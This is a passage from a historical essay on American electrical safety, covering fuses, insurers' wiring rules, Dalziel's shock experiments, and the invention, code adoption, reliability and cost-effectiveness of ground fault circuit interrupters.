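Splices were a weak point. To join two wires properly, an electrician twisted them together, soldered them, wrapped the joint in rubber tape to insulate it and added friction tape, a sticky cloth, to protect the rubber. Some electricians skipped the rubber tape, although friction tape is not an insulator. A loose or badly soldered joint has a high resistance, which concentrates the heat in one spot. By the formula above, a joint with a resistance of half an ohm carrying 10 amperes produces 10² × 0.5, or 50 watts, about as much as a soldering iron. Inside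 a wall, such a joint could glow red for a long time before anyone noticed.

Knob-and-tube wiring depended on open air, so surrounding it with insulation could make it dangerous. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, homeowners blew loose cellulose insulation into attics and walls to save heat. The cellulose surrounded the old wires, and a glowing splice that had been harmless in open air for decades could now set it on fire. The electrical code stopped allowing knob-and-tube in new work at about that time, some 40 years after builders had begun to replace it with cables.

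A fuse protects a wire from carrying too much current. It is a strip of easily melted metal that carries all of a circuit's current, and when the current grows too large, the strip melts and breaks the circuit. The fuse must melt before the wire overheats, so its rating must match the wire. A 30-ampere fuse on a wire meant for 15 amperes lets the current double, and the wire then gives off four times the intended heat. Even the right fuse will not respond to a bad splice, because the current through a glowing joint may be normal. It also does not protect a person from shock, since a current far too small to melt it can kill.

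### The insurers write the rules

Fire insurers acted quickly. In 1881, about two years after Edison lit the houses in Menlo Park, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued some of the first rules anywhere for electrical installations. In Britain, the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians published rules in 1882 for preventing fires from electric lighting, and these grew into the modern British wiring code. That same year, Parliament's Electric Lighting Act let the Board of Trade, a government department, make safety regulations with the force of law. Edison admired this arrangement because New York's officials seemed unable to work out which of them had the power to act.

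The American underwriters had no legal power over wiring, but they could set the price of insurance. They charged less for buildings that followed their rules and used approved products. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mill owner insures a building for $20,000 at 1% a year, or $200. If the insurer charges 1.5% when the wiring breaks the rules, bad wiring costs the owner another $100 a year. If an electrician charges $250 extra to do the job properly, the owner recovers that money within three years, so even an owner who doesn't care about safety or understand electricity has a reason to pay it.

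Insurers could follow the rules more easily if someone tested the equipment. William Merrill, a young engineer trained at MIT, went to Chicago to study the wiring of the World's Fair of 1893, where miles of wire ran behind walls of jute and plaster. Greshko (2025), in *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, credits this work with keeping electrical fires there to a minimum. He gives no figures, however, and UL Research Institutes, a successor to Merrill's organization, commissioned the article. The fair's worst fire, which killed 17 people, began at a badly designed smokestack.

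Insurers and equipment manufacturers then paid for Merrill to continue testing, and in 1894 he set up Underwriters Laboratories (UL) on the third floor of a Chicago fire patrol station. He first tested an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it would neither burn nor absorb water, and found that it did absorb water. Within a year he and a small team had completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. In 1898 UL published a list of devices it had approved, so insurers and electricians could decide what to accept without testing anything themselves.

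Manufacturers helped fund UL, which gave it a possible reason to be lenient, as fees from owners had done for the steamboat inspectors of 1838. But underwriters also funded UL, and they had a reason to want strict testing because they would pay for the fires if a bad product passed. UL was not lenient with an inventor who brought in a homemade acetylene generator around 1903 and challenged the engineers to find a fault. The generator blew to pieces during a mild test and covered him in plaster.

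The NEC of 1897 was a single set of rules for the whole country. It had the force of law in the cities and states that adopted it, and elsewhere insurance premiums still gave owners a reason to comply.

A single code did not immediately settle whether supply circuits should be grounded, meaning that one conductor is connected to the earth. In the early 1890s the New York underwriters condemned grounding as dangerous. Edison's utilities did it anyway, and their critics suspected them of accepting more fires to save copper. The argument lasted more than a decade. The code recommended grounding in 1903 and required it in 1913 for circuits such as the ones Edison's companies used in houses.

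As with boilers, insurers cared mainly about the losses they paid for. Arc-light companies defended their street lines by pointing out that they used wire "as required by the underwriters", which Brown called a great mistake. The rules aimed to stop buildings from burning, and a fire insurer lost nothing when a lineman died. This probably helps explain why there was a rule for indoor fires within two years, while the mayor of New York was still fighting over the street wires in 1889. It also helped that the first fire precautions, such as spacing wires apart and fitting fuses, needed little new invention.

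No one knows how many fires the rules prevented. There seems to be no reliable national series of electrical fires per wired building for 1879 to 1940. The cause of a fire is also hard to establish afterwards, because any fire destroys the insulation on nearby wires.

### The penny and the Type S fuse

An insurer's inspector could check a new house, but not the changes its owner made later. In the 1890s manufacturers began selling fuses as plugs that screwed into a holder with the same thread as a light bulb. Anyone could replace a fuse, but plugs of every rating up to 30 amperes fitted the same holder, so they could install one with the wrong rating.

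People soon had a reason to do so. Electric irons came on the market in 1905, toasters in 1911 and refrigerators in 1921. Many houses had been wired for little more than lamps, and owners at first plugged appliances into the lampholders. A 60-watt lamp on a 110-volt circuit draws about half an ampere, while a 1,000-watt heating appliance draws about nine. Running two such appliances at once would overload a 15-ampere circuit and blow the fuse.

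A householder without the right spare fuse could screw in a 30-ampere fuse or put a penny in the holder behind the blown one. The coin bridged the gap and could carry far more current than the wire could stand. The lights came back on, but the wire in the wall was now the part of the circuit that would fail first. Steamboat crews had done much the same by tying down safety valves.

The first countermeasures relied on people noticing visual cues. The code required plug fuses of 15 amperes or less to have a hexagonal cap or another distinctive top, but this did not prevent someone from installing a larger fuse in their place. In 1921 the manufacturer Bussmann added a clear window so that people could see which fuse had blown.

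To make the mistake physically difficult, the 1940 edition of the NEC required that, from November 1, 1941, plug fuse holders in new installations accept only the Type S fuse. Dini says the S comes from Fred Squires, an electrical inspectors' representative who had pressed the code committee for years. A penny could not bridge the new fuse, and a fuse rated at 16 to 30 amperes would not fit a holder meant for 15 or less. The original design still allowed a 30-ampere fuse on a 20-ampere circuit, which more than doubled the heat in the wire. A later standard prevented this by splitting the larger sizes into two groups that could not be interchanged.

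The Type S fuse made cheating harder, but the circuit breaker removed much of the temptation to cheat. A breaker is a switch that opens by itself when the current is too high, and people can simply reset it. Westinghouse brought out a household panel of breakers in the 1930s and advertised that owners seldom had a spare fuse when they needed one. Its breakers also tolerated brief overloads that would have blown a fuse. The panel usually cost less than $10, but during the Depression that was too much for all but very expensive houses. Cheaper models followed in the early 1950s, and by 1960 breakers had almost completely replaced fuses in new homes. Older houses could keep their original fuse holders, where a penny could still be used in place of a working fuse.

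## Electric shock and the invention of a switch to stop it, 1900 to 1961

A correctly sized fuse or breaker protected the wires in a house, but it did almost nothing for a person who touched one of them. Household fuses open when the current exceeds about 15 or 20 amperes. The National Bureau of Standards' *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage* (1976) gives 500 ohms as the usual estimate of the body's lowest resistance from hand to hand or hand to foot. On an American 120-volt circuit, that resistance would allow a current of

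120 volts ÷ 500 ohms = 0.24 ampere, or 240 milliamperes (mA)

A current of about a quarter of an ampere through the body can stop the heart from pumping in a fraction of a second, but a 15-ampere fuse lets through about sixty times that much. The victim draws about 29 watts, as much as a small lamp, so the fuse doesn't melt.

Most shocks are much weaker because skin resists current. A square centimeter of dry skin has a resistance of 100,000 ohms or more, but wet or broken skin may have only 1% of that. At 120 volts, a resistance of 100,000 ohms lets 1.2 mA through the body, which most people feel as a slight tingle, while 1,000 ohms lets through 120 mA, which can kill. Someone could touch a faulty lamp with dry hands for years and then die from touching it with wet ones, so household current probably seemed safer than it was.

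### What grounding protects

The 1913 code required circuits in houses to be grounded. Grounding limited the voltage indoors if lightning or a high-voltage line struck the supply wires. It also made some shocks more likely, because anyone who stood on the ground and touched the ungrounded wire now completed a circuit.

Equipment grounding, which came later, uses an extra wire to connect an appliance's metal case to the earth. If the live wire inside a washing machine comes loose and touches an ungrounded case, the case stays at 120 volts until somebody touches it. If a ground wire completes a half-ohm path, 240 amperes flow and the fuse blows at once. That is a thousand times the current through the person in the example above, so the fuse can respond to this fault before anyone gets hurt.

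According to Dini, the code required three-prong sockets in laundries in 1947 and in basements, garages and outdoor areas in 1956. The 1962 code extended equipment grounding to all new branch circuits, the circuits that supply a house's lights and sockets.

A grounded case does not help someone who touches the live wire through a frayed cord. Many hand-held appliances had only two wires and therefore no ground connection. The National Bureau of Standards reported that only about 15% of American homes built before 1970 had sockets that accepted a grounding prong. People could use adapters, but a survey of hospitals found a broken ground wire in 30 of the 45 adapters inspected. UL found that only 13% of the power tools in use were properly grounded.

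A badly repaired plug could be more dangerous than one with no ground. If someone replaced a cord and connected the live wire where the ground wire belonged, the whole case of the appliance carried 120 volts. Investigators in Australia blamed wrongly connected ground wires for 21 of 88 electrocutions.

Manufacturers also sold double-insulated appliances, which have a second barrier between the user and the live parts. These appliances had a good safety record, but water could get past both barriers. Double-insulated electric shavers killed two or three people who dropped them into a basin or toilet and reached in before unplugging them.

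Some European bathrooms had a better safeguard, the isolation transformer. It supplies a socket from a separate coil with no connection to the earth, so a person who touches one wire and a water tap does not normally complete a circuit. Transformers had been on the market since the 1880s, so builders could in principle have protected bathroom sockets this way decades before the GFCI. But a transformer large enough for an electric heater is heavy and expensive, so it is impractical to install one for every socket in a house.

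### How much current a person can survive

To design a switch that would protect people directly, engineers had to know how much current it should stop and how quickly. Part of the answer was available in 1899, when the physiologists Prévost and Battelli reported in *La mort par les décharges électriques* that weak currents caused ventricular fibrillation in dogs. During fibrillation, the heart's muscle fibers contract out of step and the heart stops pumping blood. A second, stronger shock restored the normal beat, and without one a human heart rarely recovers.

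The experiments on dogs did not show how much current a person could survive. Four decades later, Charles Dalziel, who taught electrical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the literature with Lagen and Thurston in *Electric shock* (1941). They found very little about how small household-frequency currents affect people. The question had become urgent because manufacturers were selling electric fences, insect traps and cattle prods, which all had exposed live metal by design.

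Newton (1996), in *A Look at Electrical History*, describes how Dalziel investigated the current at which a person can no longer let go of a wire, with a grant from a California committee on electricity in agriculture. He tested 28 people who had passed a physical examination and an electrocardiogram. Each held a bare copper wire in one hand and placed the other on a brass plate. Dalziel passed a current from hand to hand and asked the person to drop the wire, then repeated the test with more current. When subjects could no longer keep their hand on the plate, assistants held it there. The test ended when the current tightened the subject's muscles so much that they could not drop the wire.

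The highest current at which a person can still let go averaged 16 mA for men and 11 mA for women. (Electronics World's *Electric Shock* (1969) gives 10.5 mA for women.) A safety limit has to protect people well below the average. Dalziel and Lee (1968) estimated that 99.5% of men can let go at 9 mA and 99.5% of women at 6 mA. A group of 28 is too small to show directly what happens to one person in 200. Dalziel continued such experiments for many years, but an estimate for such rare cases still depends heavily on the curve the researcher fits to the results. All the 1941 subjects were in good health, and Dalziel never obtained reliable values for children.

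The experiments raise an ethical problem because a subject who could not let go depended entirely on the experimenter to switch off the current, and assistants had prevented him from pulling his other hand away. Dalziel later reported that people could repeatedly endure currents at their let-go level without lasting harm, but he learned this from the experiments and could not have promised it to the first subjects. A modern ethics board would probably not allow assistants to restrain a subject this way.

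A current slightly too strong for a person to let go of the conductor may kill without affecting the heart directly. Dalziel and Lee found that 20 to 40 mA across the chest may stop a person's breathing. If the current continues, the victim can lose consciousness and die within minutes.

Nobody could deliberately cause fibrillation in human subjects, so Dalziel estimated its threshold from experiments on dogs, pigs, calves and sheep. In 1946 he published an analysis of shocks lasting between 0.03 and 3 seconds. He wanted to find the current that would electrocute half of 1% of a large group of normal men. Engineers now usually quote his limit in this form, for a person weighing about 50 kilograms (110 pounds):

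current in mA = 116 ÷ √(time in seconds)

The limit is 116 mA for a shock of one second, about 67 mA for three seconds and about 670 mA for 0.03 seconds. The square of the current multiplied by the time is constant, so the formula sets a fixed limit on the energy released in each ohm of the body. Engineers often use 157 instead of 116 for a person weighing 70 kilograms.

Dalziel applied the animal results to people by assuming that the current needed to cause fibrillation rises roughly in proportion to body weight. That may be a good approximation across mammals, but he could not test it on people. The formula is best understood as a cautious estimate for healthy adults. Most people would survive a shock somewhat above the limit it gives, but staying below that limit does not guarantee survival.

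### How the switch works

A ground fault circuit interrupter makes a shock so short that the heart is likely to keep beating normally, but it does not reduce the current through the person while the shock lasts.

The circuit's live and neutral wires both pass through a ring of magnetic material. If a toaster is drawing 8 amperes, then at any moment 8 amperes flow through the ring toward the toaster in one wire and 8 flow back in the other. The magnetic effects of the two currents are equal and opposite, so they cancel.

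Suppose someone with one hand on a metal tap touches a live part of the toaster, and 0.1 ampere flows through his body to the earth. The live wire carries 8.1 amperes, but only 8 return through the neutral wire. The difference of 0.1 ampere magnetizes the ring. Because household current reverses direction 120 times a second, the magnetism keeps changing and induces a voltage in a small coil around the ring. An electronic circuit amplifies this signal and sends current to an electromagnet, which pulls the switch open. A 15-ampere fuse would keep carrying the 8.1 amperes indefinitely.

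The switch compares only the currents in the two supply wires, so it also works in an old house that has no ground wire. In a grounded appliance it can prevent the shock altogether, because as soon as the live wire touches the case, current returns through the ground wire and trips the switch before anyone touches the metal.

UL later required the switch to open within a time that depends on the current, for faults between 5 and 264 mA. The usual formula for the longest time it allows is

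time in seconds = (20 ÷ current in mA)^1.43

The next table compares this limit with Dalziel's formula for an adult weighing 50 kilograms.

| Current through the body | Possible effect if it continues | Dalziel's limit | UL's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mA | Pain, but nearly all adults can let go | Outside his data | 7.3 seconds |
| 10 mA | Some adults cannot let go | Outside his data | 2.7 seconds |
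| 30 mA | Breathing may stop | Outside his data | 0.56 seconds |
| 100 mA | Fibrillation | 1.3 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| 240 mA | Fibrillation | 0.23 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

At 240 mA, the switch must open in about an eighth of the time that Dalziel's formula allows, so the person receives about an eighth of the energy. He will still feel the shock and may fall off a ladder.

*Transistorized ground-fault interrupter reduces shock hazard* (Dalziel, 1970) describes a direct test of this protection. Archer Gordon of Statham Instruments in California gave anesthetized dogs 2,400 shocks from a 120-volt circuit with a commercial 5 mA interrupter. None of the 800 shocks from a front paw to the opposite hind paw caused fibrillation, and neither did the 800 from one front paw to the other. But 36 of the 800 shocks between electrodes on opposite sides of the chest caused fibrillation.

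Dalziel dismissed the 36 because current rarely takes that path in an accident. That is reasonable for household shocks, most of which enter through a hand. But the other results do not rule out a small risk. Even if every shock counted as an independent test, no fibrillation in 800 shocks would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 270.

He also argued that the device would protect very young children, since the current needed for fibrillation rises with body weight. This does not follow from the dog experiments alone, because a toddler can weigh less than a large dog. UL separately analyzed animal and human data and concluded that its time limits should protect even a two-year-old.

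No such switch can stop every shock. If a person standing on a dry floor holds the live wire in one hand and the neutral wire in the other, the current goes out and comes back through the ring, just as it does with a toaster, so the two currents balance and the switch stays closed. The electronics also need power, so in some designs a break in the neutral wire can disable the protection while leaving the live wire dangerous. A test button lets 6 or 7 mA bypass the ring to check that the switch still opens.

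### From 20 amperes to 5 milliamperes

In the 1920s, long before the GFCI, power companies protected high-voltage lines with switches that responded to current leaking into the earth. If a line's ordinary breaker opened at 200 amperes, its ground fault protection might open at 20 to 40. Dalziel notes that engineers considered this a great achievement, but those currents were still around a hundred times the current through the person in the example above.

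About ten years later, German engineers built devices that tripped at about 500 mA, to keep leaking current from burning out industrial machines. These could save a motor, but the worst likely shock from an American household socket is less than half that current, too little to trip them.

In the 1930s, engineers lacked both a sensitive enough switch and a good estimate of how sensitive it had to be. Dalziel supplied the estimate in the 1940s. If recognizing a hazard includes knowing how much current kills and how fast, the recognition delay for household shock lasted until about 1946, 67 years after Edison lit the houses in Menlo Park, and the invention delay was only about 10 to 15 years. The invention delay would be about 60 years if counted from the dog experiments of 1899, but nobody then knew at what current a switch had to cut the power to protect people.

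The first switch sensitive enough to protect people seems to have come from South Africa, where electric shock was a serious concern in the gold mines. Ground fault protection there typically tripped only when about 10 amperes leaked, and engineers thought 5 amperes was the lowest threshold they could reach. In 1955 Henri Rubin, an engineer at an electrical company near Johannesburg, built a system for 525-volt circuits that tripped at 250 mA. It used a cold-cathode tube, which is filled with gas and begins to conduct when the voltage across it is high enough. Several mines installed the system and it worked reliably, but 250 mA was still too high to protect people.

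Rubin then changed to a magnetic amplifier, in which a small current controls a much larger one by changing how easily an iron core can be magnetized. By early 1956 he had a 220-volt prototype that his team could set to trip at any current from 12.5 to 17.5 mA. It opened fast enough to stay well within Dalziel's limits for fibrillation. A 1956 patent supports the date, but many other details come from later accounts, so the claim that it was the first such device in the world is less certain.

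A woman's death from an electric shock at home in the mining village of Stilfontein led to the device's first use in houses. During 1957 and 1958, a few hundred homes in the village received units that tripped at 20 mA. By then a workable household safeguard existed, but hardly anyone outside South Africa had one.

French and Austrian engineers developed household devices that tripped at 25 to 30 mA. Dalziel dates these to about 1960, but according to a South African account, 30 mA devices reached France and Germany only in the second half of the 1960s. Dalziel's date seems more likely, because he wrote in 1970 that Europeans had nine years of good experience with them.

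The French device drew all the energy for opening its switch from the leaking current. This made it cheap and simple, but a current of a few milliamperes supplies very little energy to move a mechanism, and some engineers doubted that the switch would trip reliably. The Austrian version added a gas-discharge tube. To trip at a lower current, the switch needed a compact amplifier powered by the house supply.

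Rubin had considered using transistors in the 1950s but found them too unreliable, though better ones soon appeared. In 1961, Dalziel worked with the Rucker Manufacturing Company on a transistor version of the switch for American houses, though he dates it to 1962 in his article. It tripped at 5 mA, just below the 6 mA at which nearly all women can still let go of a live conductor, so a person whose body carried too little current to trip it could almost certainly let go.

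A limit that low can cut the power when nothing is wrong, because even sound wires and appliances leak a little current. If a house's wiring leaks 2 mA and three old appliances leak 1 mA each, the total is 5 mA, which is enough to trip the switch. This happened so often in South Africa that manufacturers had to withdraw their 5 mA units. After a three-year investigation, the South African Bureau of Standards accepted 20 mA as safe, and the National Bureau of Standards reported that the 20 mA units gave satisfactory protection.

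The higher setting is a reasonable compromise but gives up some protection. A person with 15 mA flowing through him may be unable to let go, and a switch set to trip at 20 mA will not cut the power. But people are tempted to remove a more sensitive switch if it cuts the power every few days, just as they had been tempted to replace blown fuses with pennies. American and Canadian standards bodies still chose 5 mA. Once Dalziel's device went on sale in 1962, a safeguard against the most common kind of fatal shock was available for American houses, but no code yet required it.

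## The GFCI in American homes, 1961 to 2026

The NEC first mentioned the GFCI in its 1968 edition, for use with swimming pools, where a wet person near a faulty underwater lamp has little skin resistance to protect him. Accounts differ on whether that edition required the device. According to *History of GFCI requirements in the NEC*, it required GFCIs for underwater lights. Ford and McCormack (1976), in *Investigation of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*, a study for the US Army, describe the device as one of two suggested ways to protect such lights. The National Bureau of Standards mentions only a recommendation for sockets near a pool. The 1968 edition therefore probably did not require GFCIs.

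The 1971 edition required GFCIs for sockets between 10 and 15 feet from a pool and for outdoor sockets at homes. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the outdoor rule applied only to sockets installed on or after January 1, 1973, which is why some histories date it to 1971 and others to 1973. Ordinary houses got their first binding requirement about 12 years after Dalziel's 5 mA switch. The two-year wait probably gave manufacturers time to bring out a GFCI that fitted a wall box, which they did in 1972.

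Later editions added one part of the house after another. This list combines the Bureau's account with those of the Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI) and Independent Electrical Contractors, a trade association.

| NEC edition | Main additions for homes |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Pools only, probably as an option |
| 1971 | Sockets near pools; outdoor sockets installed from 1973 |
| 1975 | Bathrooms |
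| 1978 | Garages |
| 1981 | Spas and hot tubs |
| 1987 | Kitchen counters within 6 feet of the sink; at least one basement socket |
| 1990 | Crawl spaces |
| 1993 | Near wet-bar sinks |
| 1996 | All kitchen counters; all outdoor sockets, including balconies |
| 2005 | Near laundry and utility sinks |
| 2011 | Within 6 feet of any sink |
| 2014 | Laundry areas, dishwashers, and sockets near baths and showers |
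| 2020 | Clothes dryers, ranges, sump pumps and outdoor equipment without a plug |

The 2023 edition extended the kitchen rule to every socket in the room, including the one behind the refrigerator. It still did not require GFCIs for ordinary sockets in bedrooms and living rooms.

### Why coverage grew room by room

In June 1969, a task force advising the National Commission on Product Safety encouraged GFCIs on all circuits that supplied ordinary 15- and 20-ampere sockets. The electrical code expanded its GFCI requirements more gradually, partly because of the price. In 1976, a GFCI for a wall socket or a breaker panel had a list price of $40 to $50 or more, though contractors usually paid less. *Economic Considerations* (Karels, 2003), a memo written for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), put the usual price at about $6, compared with $1 for a plain socket. After inflation,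 that was about 95% below the 1976 list price.

False trips were the other main objection. During the debate over the 1975 edition, one opponent wrote that the heating elements in some portable dishwashers and frost-free refrigerators leaked up to 100 mA, twenty times the current that trips a GFCI. A January 1969 standard had limited leakage to 0.5 mA for new portable appliances and 0.75 mA for new fixed ones. Ten portable appliances at the limit would leak 5 mA, so a few on one circuit would not trip a GFCI. But families who bought new houses often brought their old appliances, which might predate the standard.

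UL tried out 100 GFCIs around the country for 18 months, and they tripped 82 times. Ground faults apparently caused 46 of the trips and thunderstorms 26, and nobody could explain the other 10. If the last two groups are counted as false trips, each device had about one every four years, which most people would probably accept in a bathroom. A house with ten such devices would have a false trip about every five months, and one of these might switch off the freezer while the family was away.

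This was probably the same trial that Ford and McCormack say took place in nearly 100 homes of UL engineers, electrical inspectors and other experts. When a switch tripped, somebody investigated and usually found a defective appliance. An ordinary householder would have been less able to tell a useful warning from a nuisance trip.

The first locations on the list were reasonable choices. *An Economic Analysis of Building Code Impacts* (McConnaughey, 1978) cites a study of newspaper reports on 200 fatal shocks in homes, 91 of which happened outdoors or in bathrooms. But more than half happened elsewhere. The code did not require GFCIs in kitchens until 1987, though the CPSC's *May Is Electrical Safety Month* was already recommending them for kitchen counters and basements in 1986.

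Later additions sometimes followed particular deaths. According to Eaton's *GFCI language expansion*, a manufacturer's account of the 2020 edition, the code panel had struggled to judge how likely accidents were when it considered wider requirements. Several children's deaths helped persuade its members, including that of a child in Oklahoma who was retrieving a pet from behind a clothes dryer.

Coverage could also shrink. The 1971 edition suggested GFCIs for the sockets that supply boats at a marina, and the 1975 edition dropped the suggestion, apparently because boats leak too much current.

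### Building sites and the Army's tests

Building contractors resisted most strongly. The 1971 edition required GFCIs for temporary sockets on construction sites from January 1, 1974. Six months later, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) postponed enforcement while it reconsidered.

A New York City insurance plan for electrical employers told the code's writers that it covered about 22 million hours of construction work a year and had recorded no accident that a GFCI would have prevented. GFCI supporters had found 52 deaths on construction sites between January 1970 and September 1974 that they considered preventable, or about 11 a year nationwide. Both findings could be true because the plan covered the equivalent of only about 11,000 workers in an industry that employed several million. Even if all 52 deaths were preventable, the plan would typically go decades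 without such a death.

The Army Corps of Engineers required GFCIs on the sites it supervised. A contractors' association called them "an unproved technique" and asked the Corps to suspend the rule. The Corps refused because the devices might save lives, but it let its officers waive the requirement where false trips delayed work too much. It also commissioned the study by Ford and McCormack.

The researchers visited 12 sites between October 1975 and March 1976. At 11 of them, contractors blamed GFCIs for nuisance trips and did not think the danger of shock justified using them. Long extension cords caused trips at 80% of the sites and moisture at 70%, and defective GFCIs were reported at half. These sites probably had more problems than average, because the researchers sought out districts where contractors were complaining. In another survey, which the National Bureau of Standards quotes,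 the Corps reported that 294 contractors were satisfied with their units.

In the laboratory tests, which were harder to dismiss, 36 of 138 units failed, or 26% (the study prints 24%). Damp did the most damage. The researchers kept 21 GFCIs at about 90°F and nearly 100% humidity for four weeks, and 17 failed. They thought this was no harsher than six months to a year on some construction sites. Radio and microwave fields could trip almost every model, but Square D's latest breaker withstood them all, so better design could solve that problem.

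The study counted a unit as failed if it would not reset or would not trip. A GFCI that will not reset is a nuisance because it leaves a worker without power, but one that will not trip leaves him with power and no protection, and he has no reason to suspect a fault. The overall count of 36 combines both kinds of failure, so it measures reliability better than danger.

A less sensitive switch would have reduced the complaints. Puget Sound Power and Light, a utility in Washington State, had contractors try several trip levels. Units set at 5 mA tripped continually in wet weather or on long cords, while 25 mA units worked most of the time in all weather with cords up to 300 feet. At 35 mA, every trip was traced to a bad cord or tool. These results match the South African experience with 20 mA units in houses. Construction crews are also mostly healthy adults, so the case for a higher setting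 was stronger on building sites than in homes with small children.

Ford and McCormack still recommended keeping GFCIs on construction sites. They asked manufacturers to seal the electronics against moisture and UL to write a separate standard for a more rugged version. OSHA eventually let employers choose between GFCIs and a program of scheduled, recorded checks that cords and tools were properly grounded.

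### Devices that stopped working

A GFCI in a house faces milder conditions than one on a construction site, but it may stay in a bathroom wall for decades. UL required instructions telling owners to press the test button at least once a month, but the National Bureau of Standards thought monthly testing would be impractical to enforce in homes.

In 1999 and 2000, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association arranged for home inspectors in and around ten cities to test GFCIs. Greene (2004), in *Analysis of GFCI Data*, reanalyzed the results for the CPSC. Of 2,527 GFCIs in wall sockets, 8.3% did not work, and neither did 14.4% of 153 in breaker panels. Location made a large difference:

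| Location of socket | Tested | Not working |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 197 | 20.3% |
| Bathroom | 1,071 | 9.5% |
| Garage | 418 | 7.4% |
| Basement | 122 | 7.4% |
| Kitchen | 706 | 3.8% |

GFCIs failed most often outdoors, where the code had first required them in ordinary homes and where a person is most likely to be standing on wet ground. Humid climates raised the odds of failure by 57% after Greene allowed for age, location and other aspects of the weather. The share that did not work rose from 2.9% in homes less than two years old to 13.5% in homes 20 or more years old. The true effect of age is probably larger, because Greene had to use the age of the house as a stand-in for the age of the device, and some owners of old houses had fitted new GFCIs.

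Some of these devices still worked but had been wired incorrectly. Owners let electricians remove 90 of the 211 faulty units from wall sockets and send them to UL, where 56% worked once staff connected them correctly. A GFCI has one pair of terminals for the incoming supply and another for the sockets it protects. An installer who confuses them can leave the GFCI's own socket live after the switch opens, which is as dangerous as a broken switch to someone holding a hair dryer plugged into that socket.

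The survey's results may also be too optimistic, because inspectors mostly visited homes that were for sale, and owners tend to repair a house before they sell it.

Since 2015, UL's standard has required new permanently installed GFCIs to test themselves automatically and to cut the power or give a warning if the test fails. This replaces a monthly manual test that few people did, but only in newly manufactured units.

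### Existing houses and other countries

GFCIs spread slowly because the code exempted existing houses. The country had about 72 million occupied homes in 1975, and builders had been completing about 1.7 million a year. At that rate, it would take about 40 years to build as many new homes as already existed. The National Bureau of Standards questioned the logic of protecting new houses while largely ignoring old ones, which may have been more dangerous. But old wiring leaked more current, so a GFCI set to trip at 5 mA might have tripped constantly. The Bureau recommended measuring the leakage in old buildings and writing a standard for devices that could work there.

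Owners could add GFCI protection voluntarily. In *Easily Installed Device Protects Family Against Electrocution*, the CPSC advised owners of homes built before 1973 to replace sockets or breakers with GFCIs, and portable units were available for power tools. ESFI's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCI)* attributes to the CPSC an estimate that 43 million homes may still have no GFCI.

State adoption added further delay. Wisconsin, for example, adopted the 2020 additions about six years after they appeared. According to Deerwester (2022), writing for ESFI in the electrical manufacturers' magazine, some states had petitioned to remove the GFCI requirement for dryers and ranges.

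The American rule requiring ground fault protection for outdoor sockets came before the rules in South Africa, Denmark, West Germany and Australia described here. South Africa required the protection in homes from about 1974, Denmark in new buildings from 1975, and West Germany in bathrooms from 1984. Australia's national rules covered socket circuits from 1991, and Germany extended its requirement to most new sockets in 2007. However, the National Bureau of Standards found that Germany, Australia and South Africa had used the devices widely before the United States did.

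The larger difference was that Denmark and South Africa did not apply their rules room by room. They used less sensitive switches, typically set at 20 or 30 mA, which can protect many circuits at once without frequent false trips. In 2008 Denmark also extended its requirement to existing buildings.

### What it cost to save a life

McConnaughey, an economist at the National Bureau of Standards, estimated in 1978 that the 1975 rules for outdoor and bathroom sockets cost nearly $4 million for each life they saved. Electric shock killed about 290 people a year in 72 million homes, or 4 per million homes. At that rate, the 1.736 million homes built in a year would have about 7 deaths a year without GFCIs. If 45.5% of these happened outdoors or in bathrooms, the rules could prevent at most about 3. The cost per life was high because builders had to buy devices for all 1.736 million homes to prevent,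 at most, those 3 or so deaths a year for as long as the devices lasted.

The US Department of Transportation then valued a traffic death at $287,175 on average. By that figure, the bathroom rule was a poor investment, and money spent on roads could have saved more lives. The valuation was low by later standards, and McConnaughey thought no existing way of pricing a life was satisfactory.

By 2003 the result had reversed. Karels considered adding GFCIs to the ten or so circuits in a new home that the code did not yet cover. Consumer products had electrocuted an average of 196 people a year in 1995–99. He judged that GFCIs could address 47% of these deaths, and a UL study had found them 81% to 95% effective:

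196 × 0.47 × (0.81 to 0.95) = 75 to 88 deaths prevented a year

The CPSC valued a life at $5 million. The benefit was about $4 per year for each of 102.3 million households. Over 40 years, with future benefits discounted at 3% a year, that came to $86 to $100 per household, compared with $50 for ten devices.

The margin was thin, since the benefit was only $49.50 to $58 at a discount rate of 7%. The calculation also assumed that a GFCI lasts 40 years, which is hard to reconcile with the failures Greene reported a year later.

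On Karels's figures, fitting all 102.3 million homes at $50 each would cost $5.1 billion and prevent 3,000 to 3,520 deaths over 40 years. By McConnaughey's method, that is about $1.5 million to $1.7 million per life saved. McConnaughey's own figure of $4 million would be about $13 million in 2003 prices. The cost of saving a life had therefore fallen to roughly an eighth, mainly because the device had become cheaper, even though the easiest rooms were already covered. A cost-benefit study of a new safeguard can reject it because of a price that mass production will soon lower, and a legal requirement may help to create that mass production.

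### How much of the fall in deaths was due to GFCIs

Electrocutions in the United States fell by 78% between the 1970s and the 2010s, while the population grew by almost half. The table shows ESFI's yearly figures averaged by decade and divided by Census population estimates.

| Yearly average | All electrocutions | Consumer products | All others | All, per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–80 | 1,101 | 491 | 610 | 5.1 |
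| 1981–90 | 826 | 343 | 483 | 3.5 |
| 1991–2000 | 519 | 202 | 317 | 1.9 |
| 2001–10 | 368 | 76 | 292 | 1.2 |
| 2011–20 | 246 | 41 | 205 | 0.8 |

The risk per person fell by 85%, which is an even greater improvement than the 80% that ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* advertises. (ESFI compares 2020 with 1975, which was the worst year in its series, but makes no allowance for population.)

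Recorded deaths from consumer products fell from 180 in 2001 to 60 in 2002, while total electrocutions hardly changed, from 441 to 432. Household appliances are unlikely to have become three times safer in one year, so the way deaths were classified probably changed. If so, the 93% fall in consumer-product deaths that ESFI reports is partly an artifact. The figures up to 2001 are more reliable.

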